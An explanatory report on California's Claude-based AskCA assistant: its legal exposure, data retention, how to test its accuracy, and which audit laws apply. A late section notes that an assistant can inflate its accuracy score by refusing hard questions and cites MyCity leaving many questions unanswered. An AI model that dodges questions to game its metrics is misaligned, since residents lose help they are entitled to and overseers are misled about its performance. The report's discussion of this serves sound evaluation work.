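The regulations give CalHR a reason to test for bias. They do not require testing, but evidence of testing, or the lack of it, is relevant in a discrimination case, as are the quality and recency of the tests and what the employer did about the results. Anthropic faces less legal risk because the final version dropped a proposal to hold companies liable merely for providing such tools.

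The worker protection laws that Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, are less relevant to the tool. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists limits on workplace surveillance and a requirement that employers disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. Neither concerns advice to job seekers.

The closest fit is SB 947, which applies from July 1, 2027. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) covers every branch of state government as an employer. It defines an automated decision system as one whose simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, assists or replaces human judgment and "materially impacts natural persons". A list of suggested classifications is a recommendation. CalHR could argue that optional advice has no material impact, but that argument would be weaker for someone who spent months pursuing the wrong classification.

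Even if the tool meets that definition, most of SB 947 would not affect it. The requirements for human review and written notice apply when an employer disciplines or dismisses an employee. A broader provision, not limited to current employees, prohibits employers from using an automated system to violate civil rights laws. The Labor Commissioner could enforce it with a civil penalty of $500 per violation, but would first have to show that using the tool had violated a civil rights law.

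## What happens to the information people enter

The Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) saves the questions people ask AskCA and the answers they get for 60 days, then deletes or anonymizes them. ODI says it does not train the model on these conversations. Its web pages are less clear about who else may see a chat, and the privacy pages do not mention Anthropic.

### One message, from typing to deletion

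ODI's privacy policy asks users to leave out their address, email and protected health information. But the site also asks people to explain their situation, and someone who needs help because of an illness will find it hard to do that without mentioning their health. For example, a tester might naturally type, "I'm Elena Ruiz, in Bishop. I stopped working when I started dialysis, and I owe two months' rent. What help is there?"

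The site also collects some details automatically, including the browser, the time of the visit and the pages viewed. ODI says in the policy that these do not identify the user. But ODI's privacy notice on collection also lists the IP address, a number identifying an internet connection that an internet provider can usually match to a customer. According to the text on FindLaw, the state law on personal information that agencies collect online (Government Code section 11015.5) covers anything that reveals a "network location or identity".

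ODI may know who Ruiz is even if her message doesn't include her name, because pilot testers prove their age and residency when they sign up. ODI hasn't said whether it stores chats under testers' accounts. The 60-day limit applies to chats, and ODI hasn't given a limit for account details such as an email address.

Claude has to read the message to answer it. ODI uses automated tools to remove names, addresses and email addresses, but only "before we save any information for long-term review", so Claude probably receives the message as Ruiz typed it. If AskCA finds web pages through an outside search service, that company may also receive her search terms.

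Tools of this kind usually look for fixed patterns, such as the @ in an email address, and use a trained model to recognize names. They would probably catch "Elena Ruiz" but leave the town, the dialysis and the unpaid rent, which reviewers need to judge the answer. Bishop has fewer than 4,000 residents, so a neighbor might recognize her from the remaining details. ODI has not published an error rate for its tools or specified whether they also work on attached files and recorded speech.

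It is also unclear when the tools run. ODI may clean each chat immediately, or it may keep the original for 60 days and clean only what it wants to keep longer. The second reading fits the phrase "long-term review" better. On *About AskCA*, ODI promises to remove personal information from conversation logs but does not say when. It is safer for users to assume that their own words stay in the log for the full 60 days.

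During that time, ODI's staff review conversations. ODI doesn't say whether the project's outside evaluators, RegLab and U.S. Digital Response, see full chats or summary figures. ODI stores the data in the United States but doesn't name the company that runs the data centers. Its promise covers only storage, so Claude might process the text elsewhere.

After 60 days, ODI can either delete a chat or anonymize it. It sets no limit on how long it keeps anonymized chats, and in the conditions of use it claims an "unlimited right" to use what people submit. The Information Practices Act, the main state law on agencies' handling of personal information, allows agencies to keep only personal information that is relevant and necessary to an authorized purpose (Micheli, 2026). But this limit helps Ruiz only while her text counts as personal information. If ODI removed her name and treated the rest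 as anonymous, it could keep her account of her illness indefinitely.

### Data from the pilot research

ODI has separate rules for research with pilot testers. Under its *Research participant rights*, it can keep opinions and session recordings only as long as its analysis requires, up to two years. It says it removes personal details before analyzing the data and combines each person's responses with others'. It may share the minimum necessary data with approved state departments and partners.

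Testers can email privacy@innovation.ca.gov to see their data, correct it or have their personal details deleted. ODI promises to respond to deletion requests within 15 days, unless the law requires it to keep the information. Anonymous data stays in the analysis even after a tester leaves.

Both time limits can apply to the same words. If Ruiz asked her question during a recorded session, ODI could delete the chat after 60 days and still have a recording of it almost two years later. Only pilot testers can currently use AskCA, so ODI should explain whether an ordinary, unrecorded chat ever counts as research data. Until it does, testers can ask before a session whether ODI will record it.

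ODI also says it never connects testers' personal details to their specific comments. If that were literally true, it would struggle to find Ruiz's comments when she asked for a copy, but it may keep a participant number or some other link for a while. A request is more likely to succeed if it includes the session's date and time and the email address the tester used.

### Where the short promises go further than the detailed terms

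ODI's shortest promise about sharing is also its broadest. The other pages add exceptions or contradict it:

| Page | ODI's position on sharing |
|---|---|
| *About AskCA* | It will not share or sell users' data. |
| Privacy policy | It needs written consent to give "electronically collected" personal information to a third party. However, it may share personal information with contractors, service providers, and state or local agencies, and with government agencies for law enforcement. |
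| Conditions of use | It doesn't share information with non-state organizations unless the law requires it. |
| Privacy notice on collection | Outside service providers support the assistant. Possible disclosures include the federal government and law enforcement. |

The most plausible way to reconcile these is to treat a contractor that stores or processes chats on ODI's instructions as part of ODI. ODI would then "share" data only when it let another organization use the data for that organization's own purposes. Privacy laws often make this distinction. But few users would guess it from "We will not share or sell your data", and a private cloud company is a non-state organization in the ordinary sense.

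Some of the conflict would remain even then, because counties, city police departments and federal agencies are neither ODI's contractors nor state organizations. The privacy policy allows ODI to share information with local agencies, but the conditions of use require a legal obligation. The policy also says ODI may give information to city police and federal agencies for general law enforcement purposes, while the conditions suggest it would do so only if legally required.

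ODI doesn't say which page takes priority. Users should assume that the privacy policy's wider permissions apply, because the policy is more detailed and *About AskCA* refers readers to it. The policy is also harder to change unnoticed, because ODI says it will post changes to it 30 days before they take effect, but it can change the conditions of use without notice.

### What Anthropic receives and keeps

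AskCA has to send the text of a chat to a computer running Claude. That computer might belong to Anthropic or to a cloud company that also sells access to Claude, such as Amazon or Google. If it belongs to a cloud company, Anthropic might never receive the text. The state doesn't appear to have disclosed whose computers AskCA uses, or how long either kind of company would keep a copy of the text.

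ODI says, "We do NOT train the model based on your conversations." Strictly, this covers only ODI and not Anthropic, the company that trains Claude, though most readers will take it to mean that nobody trains the model on their conversations. ODI's staff do use chats to improve AskCA, for instance by correcting wrong answers. They can do this by changing the prepared information or the instructions that Claude receives, without changing the model.

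Persona's *Applicant Privacy Notice*, which covers a private job-matching tool that also uses Anthropic, is more explicit. It says that Persona's contract limits Anthropic to providing the service, and that Anthropic doesn't keep résumés after processing them or train on them. Anthropic has therefore accepted such terms from at least one customer, and California may well have similar ones. If so, ODI could settle the matter with a short public statement.

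The state's description of Poppy, its assistant for state employees, is vaguer than Persona's notice. In *Meet Poppy*, the California Department of Technology tells employees that their prompts stay "in the State's hands". Poppy also uses outside companies' models, so the phrase probably refers to the state's control over the data rather than where the data is sent. Users can ask ODI what happens to the information they enter in AskCA, since StateScoop reported that agencies remain responsible for privacy protections when they use generative AI.

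### Who can obtain a chat log

What happens to the information people enter into AskCA depends largely on two laws. The Information Practices Act of 1977 restricts what state agencies do with personal information, and the Public Records Act gives the public access to government records.

CalHFA's *Information Practices Act of 1977* notes that the first law applies to state government. It binds ODI but not a county that receives information from ODI. Its definition of personal information includes a person's own statements, so the law should cover Ruiz's chat if the record identifies or describes her.

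ODI may not disclose such information in a way that links it to her unless an exception applies. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.24*, ODI can disclose it to Ruiz herself, or to someone else with her written consent. That consent must normally be no more than 30 days old. LegiScan's *California 2023 AB392 Amended* (2023) reproduces several exceptions that don't depend on consent:

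- With a subpoena or court order, ODI can disclose the chat if it first makes a reasonable attempt to notify her and no law forbids the notice.
- With a search warrant, the exception has no such notice requirement.
- A law enforcement or regulatory agency can obtain it when an investigation of unlawful activity requires it, unless another law prohibits the disclosure.

For example, if Ruiz were in a custody dispute, the other parent's lawyer might subpoena her chats to argue that she was too ill to care for a child. ODI would normally have to try to warn her, and she could ask the court to block the subpoena. ODI could not hand over any chats it had already deleted.

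Agencies must also record certain disclosures. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* says the record of a disclosure to law enforcement includes the date, the agency and its purpose, and the section mentions federal agencies. Ruiz can ask ODI for what it holds about her, but under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.40*, an agency doesn't have to show people information compiled for a criminal investigation.

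Another risk is disclosure under the Public Records Act, which lets anyone request records. ODI's privacy policy says that everything it collects through the site is a public record, which people may inspect unless an exemption applies. The policy also says that "electronically collected personal information" is exempt.

That phrase has a narrow legal meaning. Section 11015.5 excludes "any information manually submitted to a state agency by a user", even if the user submits it electronically. Counsel Stack's *California § 7927.400* shows that the Public Records Act exemption uses the same definition, so the exemption protects Ruiz's IP address but arguably not the message she typed.

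The exclusion is worded clearly enough that users shouldn't rely on this exemption for their chats. Arguably, though, the exemption should be read more broadly. The definition lists medical history and financial matters as examples, and websites usually get such information because someone types it in. A court might hesitate to read the exclusion so widely that these examples meant little.

ODI would have other grounds for refusing to release Ruiz's message. The First Amendment Coalition's *California Public Records Act Primer* describes a "catch-all" exemption, specific exemptions, and several hundred more in other statutes. A stranger who asked for her chat by name would probably get nothing. A reporter who wanted 500 chats with the names removed, to check how often AskCA was wrong, would have a much better case. Some of those chats might still contain enough detail to identify the person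 who wrote them.

The same definition weakens the right to delete. Section 11015.5 requires an agency to discard electronically collected personal information when the user asks, and ODI offers deletion in those terms in its notice on collection. ODI could argue that a typed chat falls outside that definition. Its promise to research participants is broader, because it covers "personal data" without that qualification, so pilot testers would have a stronger case for deletion if they cited it. The privacy policy seems to contain a drafting error, because it offers to have information "corrected, without reuse or distribution" where the law has "discard".

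The privacy policy for CA.gov, the state's main website, warns more plainly that information people volunteer "may become a public record once it is provided" and advises them not to disclose anything they want to keep private. That policy doesn't cover AskCA, but its advice makes sense for AskCA users too.

### Résumés on CalCareers

In September, the governor's office said the Skills Matching tool "does not store personal information". The October announcement was more specific. According to *Newsom Launches AI Tool to Match Californians' Skills With State Jobs*, résumés and conversations "are not stored or saved on the website" and each use starts a new session with no retained data. *CalCareers Develops AI for Job Seekers* (2026), a local news report, attributes the same claim to the governor's office and cites no independent check.

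"On the website" may be a loose way of referring to the whole service. Read literally, the phrase would allow a copy to exist somewhere else, such as on the servers that run the AskCA engine or with the company that runs Claude. The résumé has to leave the applicant's computer for the tool to analyze it. Because each visit starts a new session, the tool won't carry over information from an earlier visit, but a log could still exist. The state counts submissions, which it can do without keeping what people submitted.

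It is also unclear which privacy policy applies to the résumé tool. ODI's policy covers anyone using an AI assistant "such as the AskCA platform". If that includes the résumé tool, the policy's 60-day chat record contradicts the claim that nothing is kept. But the privacy link on the CalCareers home page leads to CalHR's policy. CalHR's own notice on collection is dated May 18, 2026, four months before the tool was due to open, and doesn't mention AI. In the notice, CalHR promises not to distribute personal information to any third party unless the law requires it. This leaves the same question about contractors as ODI's pages do.

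CalHR says it puts a specific privacy notice on or with each form that collects personal information, so applicants can look for one before uploading a résumé. They can also ask Privacy.Officer@CalHR.ca.gov whether any contractor keeps a copy and for how long. While they wait for an answer, they can remove their name, address, phone number, email address, date of birth, license numbers and references' names from the copy they upload. These details should not affect which job classifications fit.

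### Asking about something sensitive

The safest way to use AskCA for a sensitive subject is to ask about the program without giving personal details. The answer will be less tailored, but it should still lead to the right agency.

| Subject | Risky to enter | Safer to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | "I overstayed my visa and my son is sick." | "Which health programs in California don't depend on immigration status?" |
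| Health | "I have HIV and lost my insurance." | "How do adults in Fresno County apply for health coverage after losing a job?" |
| Debt | "A collector is suing me over this bill," with the letter attached | "Where can Californians get free legal help with a debt lawsuit?" |

A county name is often enough to find local services. Users should add a zip code only if the answer depends on it, and type a general question instead of attaching a letter.

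During the pilot, ODI might be able to link even a reworded, general question to a tester's account. People who could face deportation or prosecution if someone learned their situation shouldn't discuss it with AskCA at all. An immigration or criminal defense lawyer can advise them in confidence, and many nonprofit legal aid groups do this for free. People with less serious worries can use the CA.gov service directory to find an agency without describing their problem to anyone. They can also call 211 and, before explaining anything, ask whether they have to give their name.

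Someone who has entered sensitive information should email ODI's privacy officer at privacy@innovation.ca.gov as soon as possible, and before the 60 days are up. The message should give the date and approximate time of the chat but not repeat the sensitive details. It can ask ODI to delete the chat and any session recording, to say which contractors or agencies received the text, and to confirm in writing when it has deleted its copies.

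## How to test whether the answers are right

The state has not published any measurement of how often AskCA's answers are right. The California Governor's Office's launch announcement, *Governor Newsom introduces AskCA, a new AI-powered tool for Californians* (2026), describes the answers as "backed by verified sources" and names RegLab and U.S. Digital Response as partners that help measure performance. But in its conditions of use, the California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) doesn't guarantee accuracy and disclaims liability for errors. It warns that an answer may be wrong, out of date or unsuited to the user's situation, and tells users to check anything important with the agency.

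Both positions can be true, because Claude can misread a verified source. But neither helps a resident decide how much to trust an answer. ODI could use the same disclaimer whether the tool was wrong once in a thousand answers or once in five.

By early December 2026, ODI, RegLab and U.S. Digital Response had apparently published no test results, and no journalist appeared to have either. Outsiders can't easily test AskCA while only pilot volunteers can ask it questions.

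RegLab's director, Dan Ho, told The Markup in 2025, for a story about Cal Fire's chatbot, that an agency should decide how a chatbot must perform before it picks a vendor. Ideally, he said, an independent third party would write those benchmarks. If ODI followed this advice, it already has written criteria for AskCA and could publish them with little effort.

### Old pages and small changes in wording

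CalMatters reporters tested Cal Fire's chatbot for that story, published in July 2025. The company Citibot built the chatbot to answer from two of the fire agency's websites. When the reporters asked about the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County, it replied that the fire was 50% contained as of the "latest" update. That update was six days old, and firefighters had contained 85% of the fire by the time the reporters asked. The chatbot also reported no job openings at Cal Fire when the state's jobs site listed two.

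The reporters didn't count the containment figure as incorrect, since it had been true on June 10. A scorer who checked only whether an official page supported the figure would also have passed it.

Community college chatbots had the same problem in March 2026, according to The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems*. East Los Angeles College's chatbot named a president who had left the year before and gave the wrong hours for the financial aid office. It works from a library of questions and answers that staff maintain by hand and review once or twice a year. Santa Monica College's chatbot, which uses ChatGPT and reads the college's website, got most questions right.

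AskCA searches websites, as Santa Monica's chatbot does, but it also has a knowledge base that someone has to keep current. Of these older tools' faults, outdated information is the one AskCA is most likely to share.

Small changes in wording also changed the answers. Cal Fire's chatbot listed emergency supplies when reporters asked about an "evacuation kit", but when they asked about a "go bag", it referred them to a website or said it wasn't sure. At Fresno City College, a student found out about free food on campus only when she made a typo in her question. Reporters repeated the test and got the same result.

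Claude should handle this much better than those systems did, since a current language model treats "go bag" and "evacuation kit" as the same thing. But AskCA's search could still return different pages for different wordings. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, the Albany researcher, judges government chatbots partly on whether they answer reworded questions consistently, because people facing a fire won't stop to work out the best way to phrase a question.

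The colleges' chatbots also did badly in Spanish. When asked in Spanish whether a student needs a Social Security number to enroll, the East Los Angeles chatbot told the user to visit the registrar's office to update the number. When asked the same question in English, it started discussing financial aid. AskCA's weak point in Spanish may be its search, if the best page on a subject exists only in English. Claude's Spanish is unlikely to be the main problem.

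These spot checks prove that a fault exists, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them because the reporters gave no totals.

### How New York City got to 95%

New York City had an error rate for its chatbot, but its auditors disputed that rate. The city launched the MyCity chatbot in 2023 to explain its rules to business owners. In 2024, journalists found that it told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that officials then added disclaimers, improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions it would take. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by February 4, 2026.

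New York City defended its chatbot to the end, telling auditors that it was consistently more than 95% accurate from week to week. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the city had divided by the number of prompts its system recorded instead of the number of questions people asked. Using questions asked, the auditors calculated an accuracy of between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Even those figures were too high, because the city hadn't counted answers it had marked as having "room for improvement".

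User feedback was just as easy to present in different ways. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 of them left a thumbs up or thumbs down. Fifty were negative:

50 ÷ 70 ≈ 71%  50 ÷ 2,200 ≈ 2.3%

The auditors used the first figure. The city said negative feedback was around 2.25% of all responses, which treats everyone who didn't click as satisfied. Neither figure measures how often the answers are wrong, because annoyed people are probably more likely to leave feedback, and someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

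The auditors also asked the chatbot the same question about trash disposal for businesses twice. The first time it had no information, and the second time it gave a detailed answer. Changing "NYC" to "nyc" could affect the response too. The city's weekly reports for August recorded no inconsistent answers.

MyCity's error rate is weak evidence about AskCA, which uses a different model and newer technology. The dispute over counting is more relevant. If ODI announces that AskCA is 95% accurate, readers would need to know what total ODI divided by, whether unanswered questions count, and who decided which answers were right.

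### The British assistant that also uses Claude

The best comparison available is GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for British government services whose latest version runs on Claude. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked roughly 26,000 questions. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% by March 2026. The scoring was strict, and many of the failed answers dealt with only part of the question.

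In the first pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased the question. The developers then had the assistant ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. The 90% may cover only questions that it answered. In that case, the share of all in-scope questions that got an accurate answer was:

0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79, or 79%

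The satisfaction figures are weaker evidence. The developers report that 73% of surveyed app users found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. They list 45 survey responses for the app study, and 33 and 29 out of 45 round to those percentages. If the percentages come from those 45 responses, the true share of users who found the assistant useful could be from about 59% to 84%.

AskCA's answers are harder to get right than GOV.UK Chat's because they have to combine state, federal and county pages, which may disagree or be years apart in age. GOV.UK Chat draws only on guidance published on GOV.UK. So 90% is probably an optimistic guess for AskCA at the same stage of development, although newer models may make up some of the difference.

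The British team published its scores, sample sizes and an account of what was going wrong before it opened the assistant to more people. ODI could do the same for AskCA.

### Claude's answers to voters

The results for Claude were much worse in another recent test. McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covers a study of seven chatbots before the November midterm elections. The Dewey Square Group ran the study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

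Claude did worst, giving wrong or outdated information about one time in three, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic replied that the researchers had run part of the study through its API, the interface developers use to build Claude into their products, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API answers with those on the web and found them similar.

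Even if Anthropic is right, its reply gives little reassurance about AskCA. A developer built AskCA on Claude, so it almost certainly reaches the model through an interface of this kind. In that case, ODI has to supply the instructions, searches and safeguards that Anthropic's own website provides.

The one-in-three figure doesn't carry over to AskCA, which looks up official pages and doesn't list voting among its subjects. GOV.UK Chat reached 90% with Claude, but on different questions, with different scoring and perhaps a different version of the model. People therefore can't judge AskCA by its use of Claude and need a test of AskCA itself.

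### Collecting questions and writing reference answers

A test of AskCA's answers should start with questions people have really asked. Staff who invent questions tend to write tidy ones, like "How do I apply for CalFresh?", when a real user might type "no food til friday 2 kids". ODI can take questions from pilot chats, 211 calls and agency phone lines, after removing personal details. A community group can ask its members to write down what they would ask, in their own words.

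Cal Fire had about four people test its chatbot with questions they expected the public to ask. In early May 2025, the chatbot still could not answer "What can you help me with?"

For AskCA, 200 questions would be a reasonable start, with 50 for each of the four subjects the state has announced. Some should be ambiguous, some should concern programs that have closed, and a few should fall outside what AskCA covers, to test whether its answers make that clear. ODI should also withhold part of the set from the staff who correct the assistant, because they fix the errors they find, and AskCA will look better on questions they have seen than on new ones.

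Britain's Open Data Institute, which has no connection to California's ODI, generated more than 22,000 questions and matched each to an authoritative answer from GOV.UK. This method gives a far larger sample at low cost, and the institute has published its questions and code. But generated questions may not sound like those asked by the people who need help most, and a test built this way can't detect mistakes in the official pages.

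Next, an expert on each subject should write a reference answer before seeing AskCA's, so that a well-written but wrong answer doesn't influence them. The reference answer should list the essential points, the official source and the date on which the expert checked it. Questions that involve more than one agency need an expert from each. If the experts can't agree, the testers should set the question aside and report how many they dropped. The testers should also recheck every deadline on the day of the test.

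### Asking the questions and scoring the answers

Testers should ask each question in three wordings in English and three in Spanish. For 200 questions, that gives:

200 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 answers

Spanish speakers should write the Spanish versions, since a direct translation can be clearer than what people would really type. Testers should ask each question in a new chat so that earlier messages don't affect the answer. Repeating some questions word for word would show whether AskCA contradicts itself, as MyCity did.

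Anyone planning a test this size should get ODI's permission first. The conditions of use prohibit using AskCA "for other than its intended purposes", and violations can lead to loss of access and even criminal prosecution. ODI invites volunteers to try the assistant and report errors, so an ordinary tester with a list of questions is unlikely to be penalized, but someone who sends 1,200 questions from a script might be.

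Suppose, as an invented example, that a county fund pays up to three months' rent to tenants who lost their homes in a fire. Applicants need a copy of their lease and must apply by January 15. A tester asks in December, "My apartment burned down. Can I get help with rent?" Two people should score the answer separately on five points:

| Score | What the scorer asks | An answer that would fail |
|---|---|---|
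| Correctness | Do the statements match the reference answer? | The fund pays six months' rent. |
| Completeness | Are all the essential points there? | It leaves out the lease. |
| Currency | Was it still true on the day of the test? | It gives last year's deadline. |
| Source support | Does the linked page back up the claim? | The deadline is right, but the link goes to the county's home page. |
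| Harm | What could happen to someone who relied on it? | It tells the tenant that only homeowners qualify. |

Outdated answers are also incorrect, but scoring them separately from other errors helps because they need a different fix. If an answer gives last year's deadline, somebody probably has to update a page or a knowledge base entry. If the page is right and Claude's answer misstates it, ODI has to change how the assistant works.

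A test should score completeness separately from accuracy, because answers without errors can still be incomplete. States United's *AI and Elections* found that the error rates of Google's AI and ChatGPT on voters' questions fell from 6.9% and 8.2% to zero in a later round, but the answers were often incomplete and didn't always direct voters to official sites. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of six models, found that 29% of answers to general voting questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% could seriously mislead a voter.

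An answer can also match its source and still be wrong. The White House launched an assistant, America.gov, on September 29, 2026, and promised that its answers would come only from official government sources. Gounder asked it 37 questions for the CBS News article *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* and reported both right and wrong answers. Scorers for AskCA should therefore judge correctness against the expert's reference answer and use the linked page only to check whether it supports AskCA's answer.

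The two scorers should agree in advance on a scale for rating harm, with examples. An extra click could count as trivial, a wasted trip as moderate, and a missed deadline or lost benefit as serious. They should compare their scores afterward and refine the definitions if they often disagree. Automated scoring can speed this up if people check a sample of the results.

### What the numbers can and can't show

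Suppose AskCA gets 180 of 200 questions right, or 90%. Another 200 questions would probably give a slightly different result, so the testers should report a range. A common choice is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the share that were right, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 200, this runs from about 0.85 to 0.93. The result is consistent with an error rate anywhere from about one answer in seven to one in fourteen, so ODI couldn't use it to show that AskCA had met a 90% target. The testers would need around 860 questions to narrow the range to about two percentage points either side.

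It is tempting to count the 1,200 answers as 1,200 separate results, but six versions of one question tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians adjust for this with a number ρ (rho), which is 0 if the versions behave independently and 1 if they always agree. With six versions and a ρ of 0.6, the 1,200 answers are worth only:

1,200 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 300 independent answers

The six versions of each question are still useful because they show how many questions AskCA gets right every time. If AskCA had a 90% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, it would get all six right for only 53% of questions.

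Serious errors are harder to measure because they should be rare. If testers ask 300 independent questions and find no serious error, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing none is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

An assistant with a 1% rate of serious errors would give 1,000 seriously wrong answers for every 100,000 questions. If testers find no serious errors, they can divide 3 by the number of questions to get a rough upper limit on the rate. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 questions without a serious error.

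Small user tests have a similar limit. If a fault affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 12 testers runs into it is:

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72, or 72%

A session with 12 testers, like ODI's at the job fair, would miss a fault that affects one user in ten more than a quarter of the time. Catching it with 95% probability would take 29 testers. If a fault affects only one user in a hundred, such as someone with an unusual immigration status or a rare kind of business, 12 testers have only an 11% chance of catching it. These figures assume that testers recognize the fault when they see it, and many won't, because people use AskCA to find out things they don't already know.

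A community group with one volunteer in the pilot could still learn something by asking AskCA 20 questions. Five wrong answers would be good reason not to rely on it, but even if all 20 were right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

This arithmetic does not correct for a poor choice of questions. If all 200 came from homeowners in Altadena, a tester would learn very little about how AskCA serves renters in Fresno.

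### Comparing AskCA with what people use now

Whether 90% is good depends on what people would otherwise do, which is usually to search the web, call someone or ask a general chatbot. Testers can put the same 200 questions to America.gov and to the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with web search turned on. Scorers should mark the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them.

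General chatbots are a fairly demanding benchmark for AskCA. The Open Data Institute found them mostly accurate on British government questions, with a few serious mistakes. For example, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave very long answers, and models became less accurate when researchers made them answer more briefly. California's Office of Data and Innovation should check AskCA for the same effect, since it aims to give short answers in plain language. The models in that study are now well behind the best available, so residents can probably get more accurate answers today than its scores suggest.

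The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but its account of the pilots doesn't include the consumer assistants' scores. If ODI makes a similar comparison, it should publish the scores for both AskCA and the other assistants.

Suppose AskCA gets 180 of the 200 questions right and a general chatbot gets 170. Most questions won't help to compare them, because both assistants will get them right or both will get them wrong. Suppose only AskCA is right on 20 questions, and only the chatbot is right on 10. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. This result would be weak evidence that AskCA is better, and a larger test would be needed to confirm it.

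Comparing AskCA with web search requires human participants, because a search engine returns pages that someone has to read. Researchers could give 300 volunteers the same tasks, such as finding out how to replace a lost birth certificate, and randomly assign half to AskCA and half to a search engine. They would record who found the right office and the correct next step, how long it took, and how many people were confident but wrong. The British team ran 99 remote sessions with five timed tasks each, and ODI could use a similar setup and add a comparison group.

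Phone lines are the hardest to include. A 211 operator can ask follow-up questions and notice that a caller is in distress, but callers may have to wait, and operators make mistakes too. Researchers shouldn't tie up the lines with invented calls, especially during a disaster. They could instead ask 211 to have a few operators answer the test questions at a quiet time.

*What is a chatbot, anyway?*, by U.S. Digital Response, one of AskCA's evaluators, argues that agencies should prepare their content for people's own AI assistants instead of offering AI interfaces. That argument gets stronger if AskCA does no better than a general chatbot that reads the same state pages. The state could then spend its money on correcting the pages, which would also help people who search or call.

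AskCA may still be worth having if its score is about the same, because ODI can correct a mistake once it learns of it, and residents who distrust commercial chatbots may be willing to use a public one. The state should show evidence for these separate benefits too.

### Weighing a wrong answer against no answer

An assistant can raise its accuracy score by refusing hard questions, so California's ODI should publish AskCA's answer rate next to its accuracy. In one of New York City's own reviews of MyCity, the chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have handled. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports the opposite fault in the general chatbots that the Open Data Institute studied, which rarely replied that they didn't know.

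Which fault is worse depends on how much damage a wrong answer does. Imagine two versions of AskCA, each facing 1,000 questions. Version A answers them all and gets 900 right and 100 wrong. Version B gets 820 right and 30 wrong, and refers the other 150 people to an agency. Give each version one point for a right answer and none for a referral, and take away *k* points for a wrong answer:

A: 900 − 100*k*  B: 820 − 30*k*

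The versions tie when *k* is 80 ÷ 70, or about 1.14. The cautious version is better if a wrong answer does over about 14% more harm than a right answer does good.

The same reasoning applies to whether AskCA should answer a question. If its chance of being right is *p*, answering is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). For an office's opening hours, *k* might be 1, so even a 60% chance would be enough. For the deadline of a disaster grant, *k* might be 9, so AskCA should send the person to the agency unless its chance of being right is at least 90%. People will disagree about these values, and ODI would have to choose them, ideally with residents who have missed a deadline or lost a benefit.

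Some wrong answers also do more harm because nobody finds out about them. A family that AskCA wrongly discourages may never apply, so neither the agency nor ODI will hear of the mistake. Scorers should rate such errors as more harmful than wrongly encouraging a family to apply, which the agency will catch.

Refusing to answer can also leave people without help, depending on what they get instead. Someone who reads only "I don't have information on that" may give up. New Zealand's government wanted its assistant to admit when it didn't know and quickly guide people to the right service, according to dns.govt.nz's *Humanising the machine*. The British team is working on passing users to a department's staff within the same chat. Until AskCA can do that, a scorer should count a referral as useful only if it names the right office and gives a phone number or link that works.

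## Which rules and audits apply to AskCA

No California law appears to require an independent audit of AskCA. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, the day he introduced the assistant. These laws regulate the people who audit AI systems but don't require anyone to get an audit. Several older state rules on generative AI do apply to AskCA, but there is little public evidence on whether it meets them, apart from its visible AI label.

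### SB 813 and the missing commission

SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, allows the Government Operations Agency to designate AI auditors as independent verification organizations if they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide what applicants must submit, how it will judge them, and when it will suspend or end a designation.

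Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and can stay independent of the organizations they assess. They may charge those organizations a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. Once designated, they report each year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods and on any change in funding that affects their independence.

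SB 813 does not create a commission, though press accounts differ on this. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reported that the bill establishes a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, and GovBuddy's summary, which appears above the enacted text, also describes one. Earlier versions of the bill did include the commission. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators removed it on August 24, six days before the Senate's final vote, and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency.

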